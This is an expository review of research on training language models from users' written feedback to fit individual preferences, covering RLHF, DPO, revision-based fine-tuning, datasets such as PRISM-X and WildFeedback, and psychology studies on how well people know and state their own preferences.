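# Training language models on users' written feedback to match individual preferences

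## Written feedback, preferences and the ways a model can learn from them

Given some text, a large language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, and repeats. Companies that build chatbots train such models further so that people like the answers. Much of this training relies on people choosing between two answers, which gives very little information about what they want. Users also give written feedback when they complain that an answer missed the point, ask for it again in plainer words, or sometimes describe at length what they want from an assistant. Researchers have recently begun to study whether training on this feedback can fit a model to the person who wrote it, and whether this achieves more than showing the model the same text.

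Suppose a database engineer asks a chatbot why one of her queries has become slow. The chatbot writes 700 words and uses the first 300 to explain what an index is. She replies, "Too long, and I already know the basics."

The chatbot's operator can use that comment in three ways. It can have the model revise the answer, which affects only that conversation. It can save the comment and insert it into her later prompts. A prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, including her request, any earlier turns and the operator's instructions. Or it can change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns a prompt into probabilities. The model should then give her short, advanced answers without a reminder in the prompt. The last two uses assume that she was expressing a standing preference, one that holds across her future requests. The operator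 also needs some idea of which topics the preference covers, since she may know a lot about databases but nothing about tax law.

A model can get better at revising its answers without getting much better at first attempts. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, trained models on exchanges in which a judge criticised a first attempt and the model tried again. Ordinary reinforcement learning over the whole exchange improved second attempts but hardly improved first attempts. The models had learned to use criticism when they were given it. The tasks were reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing, so the result concerns how models learn from feedback rather than individual preferences.

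### How a preference changes the weights

Researchers call the model being trained the policy and write it as π(y | x), the probability that it answers prompt x with y. Training adjusts the model's weights to make some answers more probable and others less probable.

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The trainer supplies prompts with target answers, which a person or a model has to write, and adjusts the weights to make each target more probable. For the engineer, the target might be a 200-word answer that starts with the query plan.

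Other methods need only a preference pair, which is two answers to one prompt with a label marking the better one. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes in three phases. The first is SFT. In the second, people choose between pairs of the model's answers, and the trainer fits a reward model, which gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and equal scores give one half. In the third, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the policy's weights to increase the score minus a penalty for drifting from the reference policy, a frozen copy of the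 starting model. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from. As the policy's answers become less similar to those, the score can keep rising while real quality falls, which is called over-optimisation.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the policy that would be optimal under the penalised objective and show that its reward can be read off the policy itself: it equals β log(π / π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. What remains is a loss on the policy alone. Let ρ(y) stand for log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x), the amount by which the policy has raised an answer's log-probability above the reference policy's, and let 𝔼 denote the average over all preference pairs. Then:

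$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

The loss compares two ratios. The first is the probability of the preferred answer y_w under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy, and the second is the same ratio for the rejected answer y_l. The loss falls as the first ratio grows relative to the second. The constant β sets how closely the policy is held to the reference policy. At the start of training the two policies are identical, so both ratios are 1 and every pair contributes a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Each update then pushes the policy towards y_w and away from y_l, most strongly on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

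SFT trains on a prompt and one answer, and DPO on a prompt and two answers, so neither can use a written comment directly. The engineer's comment, "Too long, and I already know the basics", must first be converted into another form, such as a rewritten answer, a label on a pair of answers, or extra input to a model that then serves as teacher. Each conversion can lose or distort what the engineer meant.

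### What each kind of feedback gives the learner

| Feedback | What the learner gets | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | How good one answer was, on a scale that people use differently | Clicks a thumb or picks a number |
| Pairwise choice | Which of two answers was better | Reads both and picks |
| Demonstration | A complete target answer | Writes it |
| Edit | A target, a preference pair and a measure of how much was wrong | Repairs the text |
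| Comment | A fault, often a remedy, seldom a finished target | Types a sentence or two |

A pairwise choice carries at most one bit, the information in a yes-or-no answer when both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. If the learner could already predict the choice nine times in ten, it gains less than half a bit on average. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) points out that the choice is also ambiguous whenever the two answers differ in several relevant ways. Suppose the engineer picks the shorter of two answers, which also skips the definitions, avoids bullet points and opens without a greeting. Any of these differences could explain her choice, and only further comparisons can show which one does. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* that comparisons also leave out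 the strength of a preference and the reasons for it.

She can give her reasons directly in a comment. Her comment identifies two faults and implies how to fix each one. But it is also vague (how short is short enough?), and people don't always describe their own tastes accurately.

*LILO* (2025) studies optimisation in which a program searches for the settings a decision-maker likes best. It found that a single natural-language statement could do better than 8 to 16 pairwise comparisons, mostly at the start of the search. Results in that setting can be checked against a known utility function. Chat has no such function, so the same ratio should not be assumed there.

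Written comments add little information about which answer most people prefer, but a good deal about questions that a choice between two answers can't settle. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey, analyses HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several annotators chose between two answers, scored them and explained their reasons. One annotator's choice alone supplied most of the information needed to recover the majority's preference, and the written reasons added little. Both the choice and the majority's preference record only which answer is better, not why. The text was more informative about how strongly an annotator preferred the winner, adding about 0.89 bits beyond the choice, compared with roughly zero when the texts were shuffled among annotators.

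A demonstration carries far more information than a comparison but takes longer to write. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), paid workers took about four minutes to write a summary and a minute and a half to compare two, on top of two and a half minutes' reading. The paper estimates that a comparison yields less than one bit of information and a demonstration potentially thousands. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024) tested the difference for a single person, an author who wrote demonstrations and also labelled 500 preference pairs. Training on pairs sampled from the original model never brought it to the demonstrated behaviour, because both answers in a pair were usually far from what the author wanted. Even after a first round of training on the demonstrations, it would have taken more than 500 pairs to match the method that used demonstrations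 throughout. The data come from one person, but a model's initial answers should be similarly far from what anyone with unusual tastes wants.

Still, most people find it easier to judge an answer than to write one. In *Preference Data*, Lambert gives this as a core intuition for why preference data works so well.

Edits require less extra effort from users, since a user who needs the email will fix the draft anyway. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) shows that one edit supports three kinds of training: SFT on the edited text, DPO with the edited text preferred to the original, and reinforcement learning that penalizes the amount of editing. If the user fixes only the worst problems, the edited text is a poor target for SFT, but it is still better than the original, so the preference pair remains valid for DPO. However, an edit doesn't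 include the user's reason for making it. If the engineer had deleted the first 300 words, the learner could not tell whether she objected to the length or the level.

Writing a comment takes more effort than clicking a button but less than writing a demonstration. In *MINT* (2023), a test of models that work through tasks over several turns, people took 96 seconds on average to write one turn of feedback. This isn't comparable to the minute and a half for a comparison of summaries, because the tasks differ. For ordinary users, the time matters less than the interruption. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google. The developers clicked thumbs up or down on 0.6% of turns, while the wording of their ordinary messages showed satisfaction or annoyance on about 8%.

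### The comments people write unasked

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) sorted spontaneous feedback into five classes and counted the instances of each by hand in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with 25 models.

| Class | Typical wording | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
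| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error, without one | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Praise | "Thank you!" | 9 |

These 101 cases came from 77 of 223 conversations. The paper gives the share as about 30%, but it is closer to 35%. The engineer's comment belongs in the second row, where feedback identifies both the error and how to fix it. Feedback in the third and last rows contains little beyond a verdict. Don-Yehiya and colleagues explain that praise is rare because users gain nothing from giving it, whereas a correction may get them a better answer.

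In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found that more than half of these messages were feedback. In the LMSYS conversations, the share rose from 43 of 74 second messages to 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onwards. In 34 conversations from WildChat, a collection of everyday exchanges with ChatGPT, it rose from 30 of 34 to 85 of 86.

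Those figures overstate how often a typical user comments. The earlier count had already found feedback in all of the LMSYS conversations. Long conversations are also partly long because something went wrong. In the Google data, conversations with negative sentiment lasted about ten turns and neutral ones about four. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader count, which used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat. Renewed attempts with feedback made up 26.5% of all messages and 83% of those after the fifth turn, while praise made up 1.25% of all messages. The first label is broad, covering any message that refines the original request.

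People now correct coding agents at a similar or higher rate. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers, and in those that used Claude Code, users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts. That includes reports that the code failed, which give no information about the developer's preferences. So users write many comments, but only some are about taste, and none of these counts measures how many.

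### The average user and the engineer

Most training pools everyone's feedback, which can cancel out opposing preferences. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which user A prefers a formal answer to a casual one, user B prefers the reverse, and one reward model has to fit both. If d is the formal answer's score minus the casual one's, the best fit under the Bradley–Terry model maximises log σ(d) + log σ(−d), which gives d = 0. The reward model therefore scores the two answers equally, even though each user prefers one of them. If six users in ten prefer the formal answer, d becomes positive and the policy favours that answer for everybody. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes the result as optimising for an average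 user who may match no real person.

Jin and colleagues used a language model to summarise what 5,000 WildChat users seemed to want. About 60% preferred expert-level answers and 24% preferred answers for beginners. On length, 50% preferred expansive answers and 36% preferred concise ones. A model that followed the larger group each time would probably give the engineer answers at the right level but too long for her.

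Matching one person's preferences means learning a policy or a reward model that also depends on who is asking. The relevant data are then that person's own feedback, and there may be very little of it. The dataset must also record which feedback came from the same person. The PRISM dataset, which *PRISM-X* (2026) uses, does this for 1,500 participants in 75 countries. It links each person's ratings of answers to a short description they wrote of how an AI should behave.

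### What remains to be shown

It is unclear whether a model can learn anything from users' comments beyond the verdict, even when feedback is pooled across users. When Liu and colleagues trained models on answers rewritten to address users' complaints, the content of the complaints helped on a benchmark of short questions but not on one of longer, harder questions.

Even if written feedback provides a usable signal, training on it still needs a justification. Song and colleagues justify it by assuming that feedback is missing when the model answers a new request. But feedback may still be available for a returning user, because the operator can store the engineer's sentence and paste it into every prompt. This takes almost no effort and leaves no training to undo if she changes her mind. Misra and colleagues reply that users do not list all their preferences, may not be aware of them, and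 may find them hard to describe. That is a good argument for learning from behaviour such as edits, but a weaker one for learning from comments, which are preferences that users have already put into words.

It is also hard to tell whether either approach has worked. Researchers often use a simulated user (a language model that plays a person from a written profile) or an LLM judge (a language model that decides which answer is better). On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether models can recognise the answer that suits a particular user, the strongest model, Gemini-3-Flash, scored no higher than 76% accuracy in any domain. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained to rate personalised answers reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, and the better LLM judges did about as well. Trained human annotators, who were rating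 answers meant for somebody else, agreed with one another only moderately, and the paper concludes that users should ideally judge the answers themselves.

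## What a written comment reveals about a preference, and what it leaves out

Training a model on what people write makes sense only if the writing tracks what they want. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. People know what they prefer.
2. They can put it into words.
3. They write it down often enough, and honestly enough.
4. A model can read it correctly.

Each premise can fail. Comments from people with no real preference add noise to the training data. If someone misstates her reason, her verdict (the bare judgement that an answer was good or bad) is still correct, but her explanation teaches the wrong lesson. If only annoyed people write comments, the sample is unrepresentative. And a model that misreads an accurate comment learns something the commenter didn't mean.

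Most of the evidence on whether people know and can say what they prefer comes from older psychology studies, in which people judged stockings, faces and jam rather than chatbots.

### Explaining one's own judgements

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually all denied it.

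Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a judgement by asking themselves what would plausibly cause such a judgement, not by remembering how they made it. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this idea by having women read a long file on a job applicant. The experimenters varied five facts in the file, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee at her interview. The readers judged her on four qualities and then estimated how much each fact had swayed them. Other people, who had not seen a file, guessed how such facts would affect their own judgements. The table gives the correlations.

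| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports and the true effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers accurately reported what had influenced their judgements of intelligence, where everyone knows what is supposed to count, and outsiders were just as accurate. On the other three judgements, the readers' reports bore almost no relation to what had influenced them.

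For personalisation, the right-hand column matters more. A user's account of herself adds nothing if any outsider would have guessed the same. A language model is trained on a vast number of people's explanations of themselves, so it should predict preferences very well even without a comment. A comment is therefore useful only if it improves the model's predictions of that user's preferences. Nisbett and Wilson propose much the same standard for self-knowledge, counting a report as awareness only when it is more accurate than an observer's.

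They also list weaknesses in their evidence. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions were no better than their subjects' reports. People may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The studies also don't rule out that people could report accurately in some conditions, for instance if they were coached or interrupted in the middle of a judgement.

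*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* objects that agreement between subjects and outsiders is a confounded test of whether subjects have access to their own thinking, and that questions asked after an experiment carry cues about the expected answer. Other critics reanalysed the job-applicant data with different statistical tests and found that the readers did have some access. More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argued that sceptics who cite the stocking study misunderstand what introspection is supposed to reveal. Also, because the pairs of stockings were identical, nobody had a well-founded preference to explain. The study therefore shows how readily people give a reason when asked, but much less about how well they explain a preference they really hold.

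In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested whether people know how they make choices. In five studies, people chose between options that differed in several ways, such as homes to rent or films, and then reported how they had chosen. The researchers used a computational model to infer the process from the choices, and checked the reports against it. People were more accurate than well-informed observers, and the researchers concluded that people often know how they made such choices. If so, a comment can tell a language model something it could not have guessed. The result may carry over only in part to comments on chatbot replies, since it is easier to separate a flat's rent from its distance to work than a paragraph's length from its tone.

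Nisbett and Wilson are sceptical of people's explanations of their own judgments, but they accept that people know their own sensations, evaluations and plans better than an observer does. They also accept that people explain themselves correctly when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and few other causes are plausible. When the database engineer told her chatbot, "Too long, and I already know the basics," she knew she was bored, and 300 words on what an index is are a noticeable and plausible cause. Her comment would be less reliable if she called an answer unconvincing after reading a better one a minute earlier, because Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be especially bad at noticing the effects of order and contrast.

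### Reasons for choices people did not make

Studies like the one with the stockings show that a group's explanations are wrong, but not which individual is wrong. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to identify individuals whose explanations were wrong. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked participants to explain their choice. Participants immediately noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%), or at most 26% if every later sign of suspicion is counted.

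The explanations for swapped faces were as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. People must have invented some of them, because they praised a feature that the chosen face did not have. Other explanations reflected the original choice, as when someone who had picked a smiling face was handed a solemn one and praised its smile. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness. Their laboratory later found it with the taste of jam and the smell of tea, where people noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

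People can also justify choices they didn't make when the options are chatbot answers. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses, as the annotators who produce preference data do. For four of each person's 20 pairs, the next page presented the rejected response as their choice and asked them to justify it. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that explained how Lucifer came to be linked with the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which confused Lucifer with the planet itself, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

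That figure probably overstates how completely people were fooled. The language models that coded the justifications counted a swap as detected only if the participant said they had not picked the response, so someone who only criticised it counted as fooled. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, and some justifications described the original choice. Participants also had no easy way to object. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) gave 80 people a button labelled "I actually prefer the other face". Participants pressed it in 1.6% of ordinary trials, so they knew how to use it, but they still accepted 77% of swapped faces. The paper also cites several studies in which people who missed the swap were no keener than others to make a good impression.

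A trainer who collected justifications like these would get fluent, plausible text attached to the wrong answer. This is a serious problem for datasets that ask annotators to explain every choice, but probably a smaller one for the engineer's complaint. She wrote unprompted because something had annoyed her, and the answer was still on her screen. The swaps, by contrast, involved unfamiliar items that people had been told to choose between, and Vogel and colleagues note that the strength of a preference affects how often people notice them.

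### When giving a reason changes the preference

People may report a preference badly, and reporting it may also change it. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students rate strawberry jams and compared the ratings with those of experts. Students who first analysed the reasons for their feelings agreed less with the experts than students who only rated the jams. In a second study, 243 students judged college courses, some after analysing their reasons and others after evaluating every attribute of every course. Both exercises moved their judgements away from expert opinion. The usual explanation is that people think of the reasons that come to mind easily and then adopt the attitude those reasons imply.

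A personalised model should serve someone who likes cheap jam, so agreement with experts is the wrong target for it. The relevant finding is that the students' preferences changed when they gave reasons. If writing a comment also changes a user's preference, the operator will train on a preference that the request for a comment helped to create, and the user may not hold it next week.

Vogel and colleagues found something similar without asking participants for an analysis. In one condition, the computer dragged the participant's cursor to the wrong place but then showed the face they had wanted. Participants rejected that face in 59% of trials, and when they saw the pair again, they were 2.6 times less likely to choose it. Later choices did not shift reliably after an ordinary swap.

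A written comment may also not reflect a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, place responses on a scale from answers with no preference behind them, through preferences formed on the spot, to settled ones. They studied pooled ratings rather than comments, and found that removing the least consistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They expect unsettled preferences mainly on value-laden questions and think that people have firm views when one answer is clearly better. On that reasoning, a complaint about length is fairly safe to learn from, but a complaint that an answer about immigration was unfair is less so, because the same person might judge it differently if the question were worded another way.

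### Who comments, and who stays silent

Even an accurate comment can mislead if it comes from an unusual moment. Product reviews are the best-studied example. On Amazon, ratings for many products cluster at five stars, with a smaller cluster at one star and few in between. *Can Online Reviews Reveal a Product's True Quality?* (Hu, Pavlou and Zhang, 2006) explains this with a "brag-and-moan" model, in which delighted and disgruntled buyers write reviews and buyers with moderate opinions mostly don't. The average review therefore may not match the average buyer's opinion. Buyers are also a selected group, since few people buy a product they expect to dislike.

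Chatbot users have little reason to brag, so their comments are mostly negative. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that praise was rare in the comments they counted.

Suppose the engineer receives 100 answers, of which 70 suit her and 30 are too long. She complains about six of the long ones and says thank you once. An operator who looks only at her comments concludes that she dislikes nearly everything. An operator who counts silence as approval makes a worse mistake, because he records the 24 long answers she didn't complain about, 80% of all the long ones, as answers she likes.

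A missing comment doesn't reliably signal approval, because users stay silent for many reasons. A user may have skimmed past the answer's introduction, been short of time, asked a colleague instead, or given up on the chatbot for that kind of question. She may also have liked a bad answer because she missed an error in it. It is safer to treat the absence of a comment as missing data. An operator could also ask for opinions on a small random sample of answers to learn how uncommented answers compare with the others, but this would bring back the problems with reasons given on request.

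The evidence on honesty is more reassuring, with little sign that people soften their criticism out of politeness. In *PRISM-X*, 530 real people talked to four models, and a language model gave 90% of their messages the lowest possible score for flattery and needless agreement. However, the participants were paid to evaluate the models, so they had little reason to be polite. Ordinary users may exaggerate instead, if calling an answer useless gets it rewritten faster. Sincere feedback can also reward bad behaviour, for instance when people like being agreed with.

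### Three uses of a review

People who want to personalise a model are drawn to reviews because so many already exist. They can use a review in three quite different ways. Suppose the engineer once wrote of a keyboard, "Loud. Cable too short. Sent it back."

The review is evidence of her taste in products, so a shop can use it to recommend a quieter keyboard. It is also a sample of her writing, which a model could imitate when drafting messages in her name. But it doesn't contain a judgement of a model's answer. Inferring that someone wants short answers because they write in three-word sentences is a guess. Many people write tersely but read at length, and she may want every detail when she is choosing a database. Predicting her next purchase or writing a convincing review in her style therefore doesn't show that a system can answer her questions the way she likes.

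Recommender systems have the longest record of attempts to learn from such text. Researchers expected reviews to improve predictions because they can explain why someone liked a film, while a rating records only how much. Sachdeva and McAuley (2020), in *How Useful are Reviews for Recommendation?*, re-examined this work and found several cases in which the leading review-based methods failed to beat existing baselines, especially outside a few narrow settings. Some of the reported progress came from papers that had copied results from one another despite differences in data or set-up. One likely reason the methods did not do better is that the star rating already records how much the reviewer liked the product, and much of the text describes the product rather than the reviewer.

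The systems of that period turned reviews into lists of numbers. Language models made it possible to turn them into a description that a person can read. In *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*, Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) started from reviews of films and hotels, with an average of 60 reviews per user for the films and 33 for the hotels. Their method looks for features that a user keeps mentioning, such as the pool or the plot, and scores each feature f by

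$$U(f) = |r_f| \times \text{cov}(f) \times \text{sig}(f)$$

Here r_f summarises the user's ratings of items whose reviews single out that feature, cov(f) is the share of the user's reviews that do so, and sig(f) lowers the score when there is little evidence. Because the formula ignores the sign of r_f, strong dislikes count as much as strong likes. A language model then reads five reviews for each of the top five features and writes a short profile. A second model, trained on these profiles, predicts how the user will rate a new item.

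Its predictions were about as good as those of established recommenders. This is a better result for text than Sachdeva and McAuley's, but it doesn't contradict theirs, because the formula uses star ratings to choose the features. The profile therefore contains information from the ratings as well as the writing, and even so it only matched those recommenders. Its main advantage is that a user can read and correct it, although in the study language models stood in for the users who would write and edit the profiles. Ramos and colleagues also cite earlier work in which paid workers described their own tastes. When very few ratings were available, a language model that read those descriptions did about as well as a standard method based on ratings. People's own words seem to be most useful when the system knows little else about them.

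### Preferences that last

*PRISM-X* offers the strongest evidence that what people write about their preferences is steady enough to train on, though the psychology might suggest otherwise. Its evidence comes from real individuals writing about AI. For the original PRISM dataset, participants wrote descriptions of how an AI should behave. About 22 months later, 530 of them took part in a new experiment, mainly intended to compare ways of personalising a model. The researchers showed them their old descriptions, and 488 (92%) agreed or strongly agreed that the text still represented their preferences.

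In the meantime, the share of participants who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. Yet when the researchers sorted the statements by theme, only the wish for personalised guidance had become significantly more common, rising from 42% of participants to 50%.

The 92% is weaker evidence than it appears, though. When the researchers invited participants to edit their statements to match their current views, 47% made changes, averaging about 120 characters. Some only tidied the wording, but others added exceptions to a rule, dropped it, or made it depend on the situation. Choice blindness may also have raised the figure, since people readily endorse a position presented as their own. A stricter test would have participants write a new statement without seeing the old one, then compare the two. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that people make up their preferences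 afresh each time. An operator who stores a general statement like these can probably rely on most of it for a year or two.

In the same experiment, which model appeared to be a person's favourite depended on how preference was measured. Participants talked to the four models side by side, then rated them, ranked them and named the most they would hypothetically pay for each. These explicit measures agreed fairly well. Ratings and payments, for example, gave the same favourite 72% of the time. The researchers also recorded which model each person spoke to first after seeing the opening answers, and how much they wrote to each. These behavioural measures gave the same favourite as the explicit ones in only about 30 to 39% of cases, compared with the 25% expected by chance with four models.

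People may write more to a model because they enjoy the conversation, or because they have to keep correcting its misunderstandings. The low agreement between users' explicit judgements and how much they write therefore doesn't prove that the judgements were wrong. It casts at least as much doubt on inferring preferences from behaviour as on inferring them from text. It also means that an operator who trains on one of these signals should not expect to improve the other.

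### Why a stable statement can be incomplete

It would be easy to conclude from the 92% that the statements captured what people want. To see why that doesn't follow, split how much a person likes an answer y into two parts:

$$u(y) = s(y) + h(y)$$

We can split a user's preference into s, which covers everything in her written statement, and h, which covers everything she left out. Asking her whether the statement still holds tests only whether s has changed. She would give the same answer whether h was zero or decided most of her choices.

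h will often decide which answer a person prefers. Many participants asked for an AI that was truthful, unbiased and polite. Suppose that four chatbots all meet those requirements about equally well. Then s is the same for all four answers, and any preference among them comes entirely from h. A participant's statement can't help a model choose between those answers, even if she never changes her mind about it. A comment such as the engineer's is specific enough to separate two answers, but it covers only what went wrong that day. The engineer had no reason to mention that she likes examples in SQL, because the answer already had some.

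Ghafouri and colleagues list four marks of a genuine preference: it is stable over time, survives a change of wording, fits with the person's related attitudes and predicts what she actually chooses. Prediction comes closest to testing whether a statement of the preference is complete, because a statement that leaves out something important will lead to wrong predictions about some of her choices.

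### Whether a model reads the text correctly

*PRISM-X* tested whether GPT-4o could rank the four models as each participant would. The researchers gave it the participant's demographic details, written statement and description of their values, along with transcripts of their conversations with the models. GPT-4o picked the right favourite in 40.1% of trials, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings, taken in the same sitting, agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. With the profile and transcripts, GPT-4o therefore got about a third of the way from guessing to the rate at which people agreed with themselves.

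The rest of the gap may have arisen because participants hadn't written down what would decide their choice, or because GPT-4o failed to use what they wrote. GPT-4o was at least partly at fault. It ranked the model shown first as best in 34% of trials and the one shown last in only 15%, even though the transcripts were in random order. The human participants only slightly favored one position. Models have improved a lot since GPT-4o, and a newer one might use the same profiles better, but it could only guess at preferences nobody had written down, based on what similar people like.

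A model can also keep misreading a person's comments even when they are consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each may use the word the same way for years, so a consistency check would not reveal the problem. If the engineer calls an answer unhelpful because it contained no code she could run, and the model interprets this as a request for more explanation, every further complaint will make its answers longer. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest finding out directly how people interpret such words, which a chatbot could do by asking her what was missing.

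## Training on answers revised or ranked in the light of comments

Even if a model interprets the engineer's comment correctly, the trainer still has to turn it into a target answer for SFT or a preference pair for DPO. Most researchers have a model write a better answer using the comment, or keep only the user's verdict on the old answer. Others train the model on the comment's own words. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) orders such methods by how much of the comment they keep, from the full critique to a single number.

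### Training on a revised answer

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, set out the basic recipe. Applied to the database engineer, it goes like this:

1. Take her question, the 700-word answer and her comment, "Too long, and I already know the basics."
2. Give all three to a model and have it write several revisions.
3. Choose the revision that best follows the comment.
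4. Fine-tune the policy to give that revision in reply to the question alone, without the first answer or the comment in the prompt.

After the last step, the policy should manage at the first attempt what it previously managed only with her help.

These methods require a reviser that can follow comments. Scheurer and colleagues tested this by giving versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 sentences with up to ten offensive words and telling them which ones, at most three, to remove. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time. A version with about 7 billion weights did so 8.7% of the time, and the two smallest about 1%. The researchers therefore used only the largest models. This limit applied to the models of 2022, and more recent studies have used revisers with 7 or 8 billion weights.

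The researchers then wrote comments on 100 machine-made summaries of Reddit posts, sampled 20 revisions of each summary, and kept the one closest in meaning to the comment. After fine-tuning on these revisions, GPT-3 wrote summaries that readers preferred to the Reddit users' own 51% of the time, compared with 44% after fine-tuning on the unrevised summaries. With only 100 test posts, each figure has a standard error of five points.

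Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, repeated the work with 5,000 comments in which paid annotators named the most important fault in each summary. The win rate in the table is the share of comparisons in which readers preferred the model's summary to one written by an annotator.

| Model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Instruction-following GPT-3, no further training | 22.5% |
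| GPT-3 after SFT on unrevised summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 after SFT on the annotators' summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 after SFT on revised summaries | 31.3% |
| The same, with a reward model picking the best of 64 summaries | 50.8% |

The annotators' summaries were a harder standard than the Reddit users' own, which partly explains the drop from 51% to 31.3%. Training on revisions did better than training on first drafts, but only by four points. The model drew level with the annotators only with the help of a reward model that had learned from choices between pairs of summaries. (The last figure also comes from a separate round of judging.)

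In further tests, readers preferred the revised summary to the original 59.4% of the time when the model had seen no comment and 63.9% when it had seen one, so most of the improvement came from trying again. The comment had a larger effect on whether the model fixed the fault the annotator had named, raising the share of revisions that did so from 30.8% to 49.6%. Choosing the best of five revisions raised it to 57.4%. If the training data were similar, about four in ten of the target summaries still had the fault the annotator most wanted to remove.

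Choosing among revisions is also difficult. Picking the revision closest in meaning to the comment had worked with the researchers' own comments, which often described the ideal summary, but with the annotators' more varied comments it was no better than picking at random. Scheurer and colleagues instead asked a model whether each revision incorporated the feedback, and readers preferred its choice to a random revision 56% of the time. They preferred the longest revision to a random one 65% of the time. Longer may well be better for summaries of at most 48 tokens, but a selector that had learned to prefer length would give the engineer the opposite of what she asked for.

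### Turning comments into pairs and labels

A revision and the answer it replaces also form a preference pair. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) built such pairs from WildChat, a collection of everyday ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o searched 148,715 conversations for 18 signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, such as thanks or a request for a revision, and found at least one in about 12.8% of them. It then summarised what each user seemed to want, for instance that "the user prefers concise and direct answers", and wrote a new answer with the summary as an instruction. Pairing each new answer, as preferred, with the answer that had drawn the complaint, as rejected, produced 20,281 pairs.

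In another version of the dataset, the model to be trained wrote both answers, and its prompt included the summary for only one of them. In GPT-4o's evaluation, small models' attempts at the preferred answer fitted the user's wishes better only about half the time, compared with over 70% for GPT-4o's own attempts. Shi and colleagues discarded the small models' attempts that did not fit better.

Models trained on WildFeedback improved on general benchmarks, but most of the gain didn't depend on users' comments. On AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the length-adjusted score of Microsoft's small Phi 3 rose from 24.3% to 34.9%. Shi and colleagues also trained Phi 3 on pairs made without user feedback, for which GPT-4o wrote two answers to each prompt from an existing dataset and picked the better one. Training on these pairs alone raised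 the score to 32.5%. Another small model, Qwen 2, did slightly better with these pairs than with WildFeedback's.

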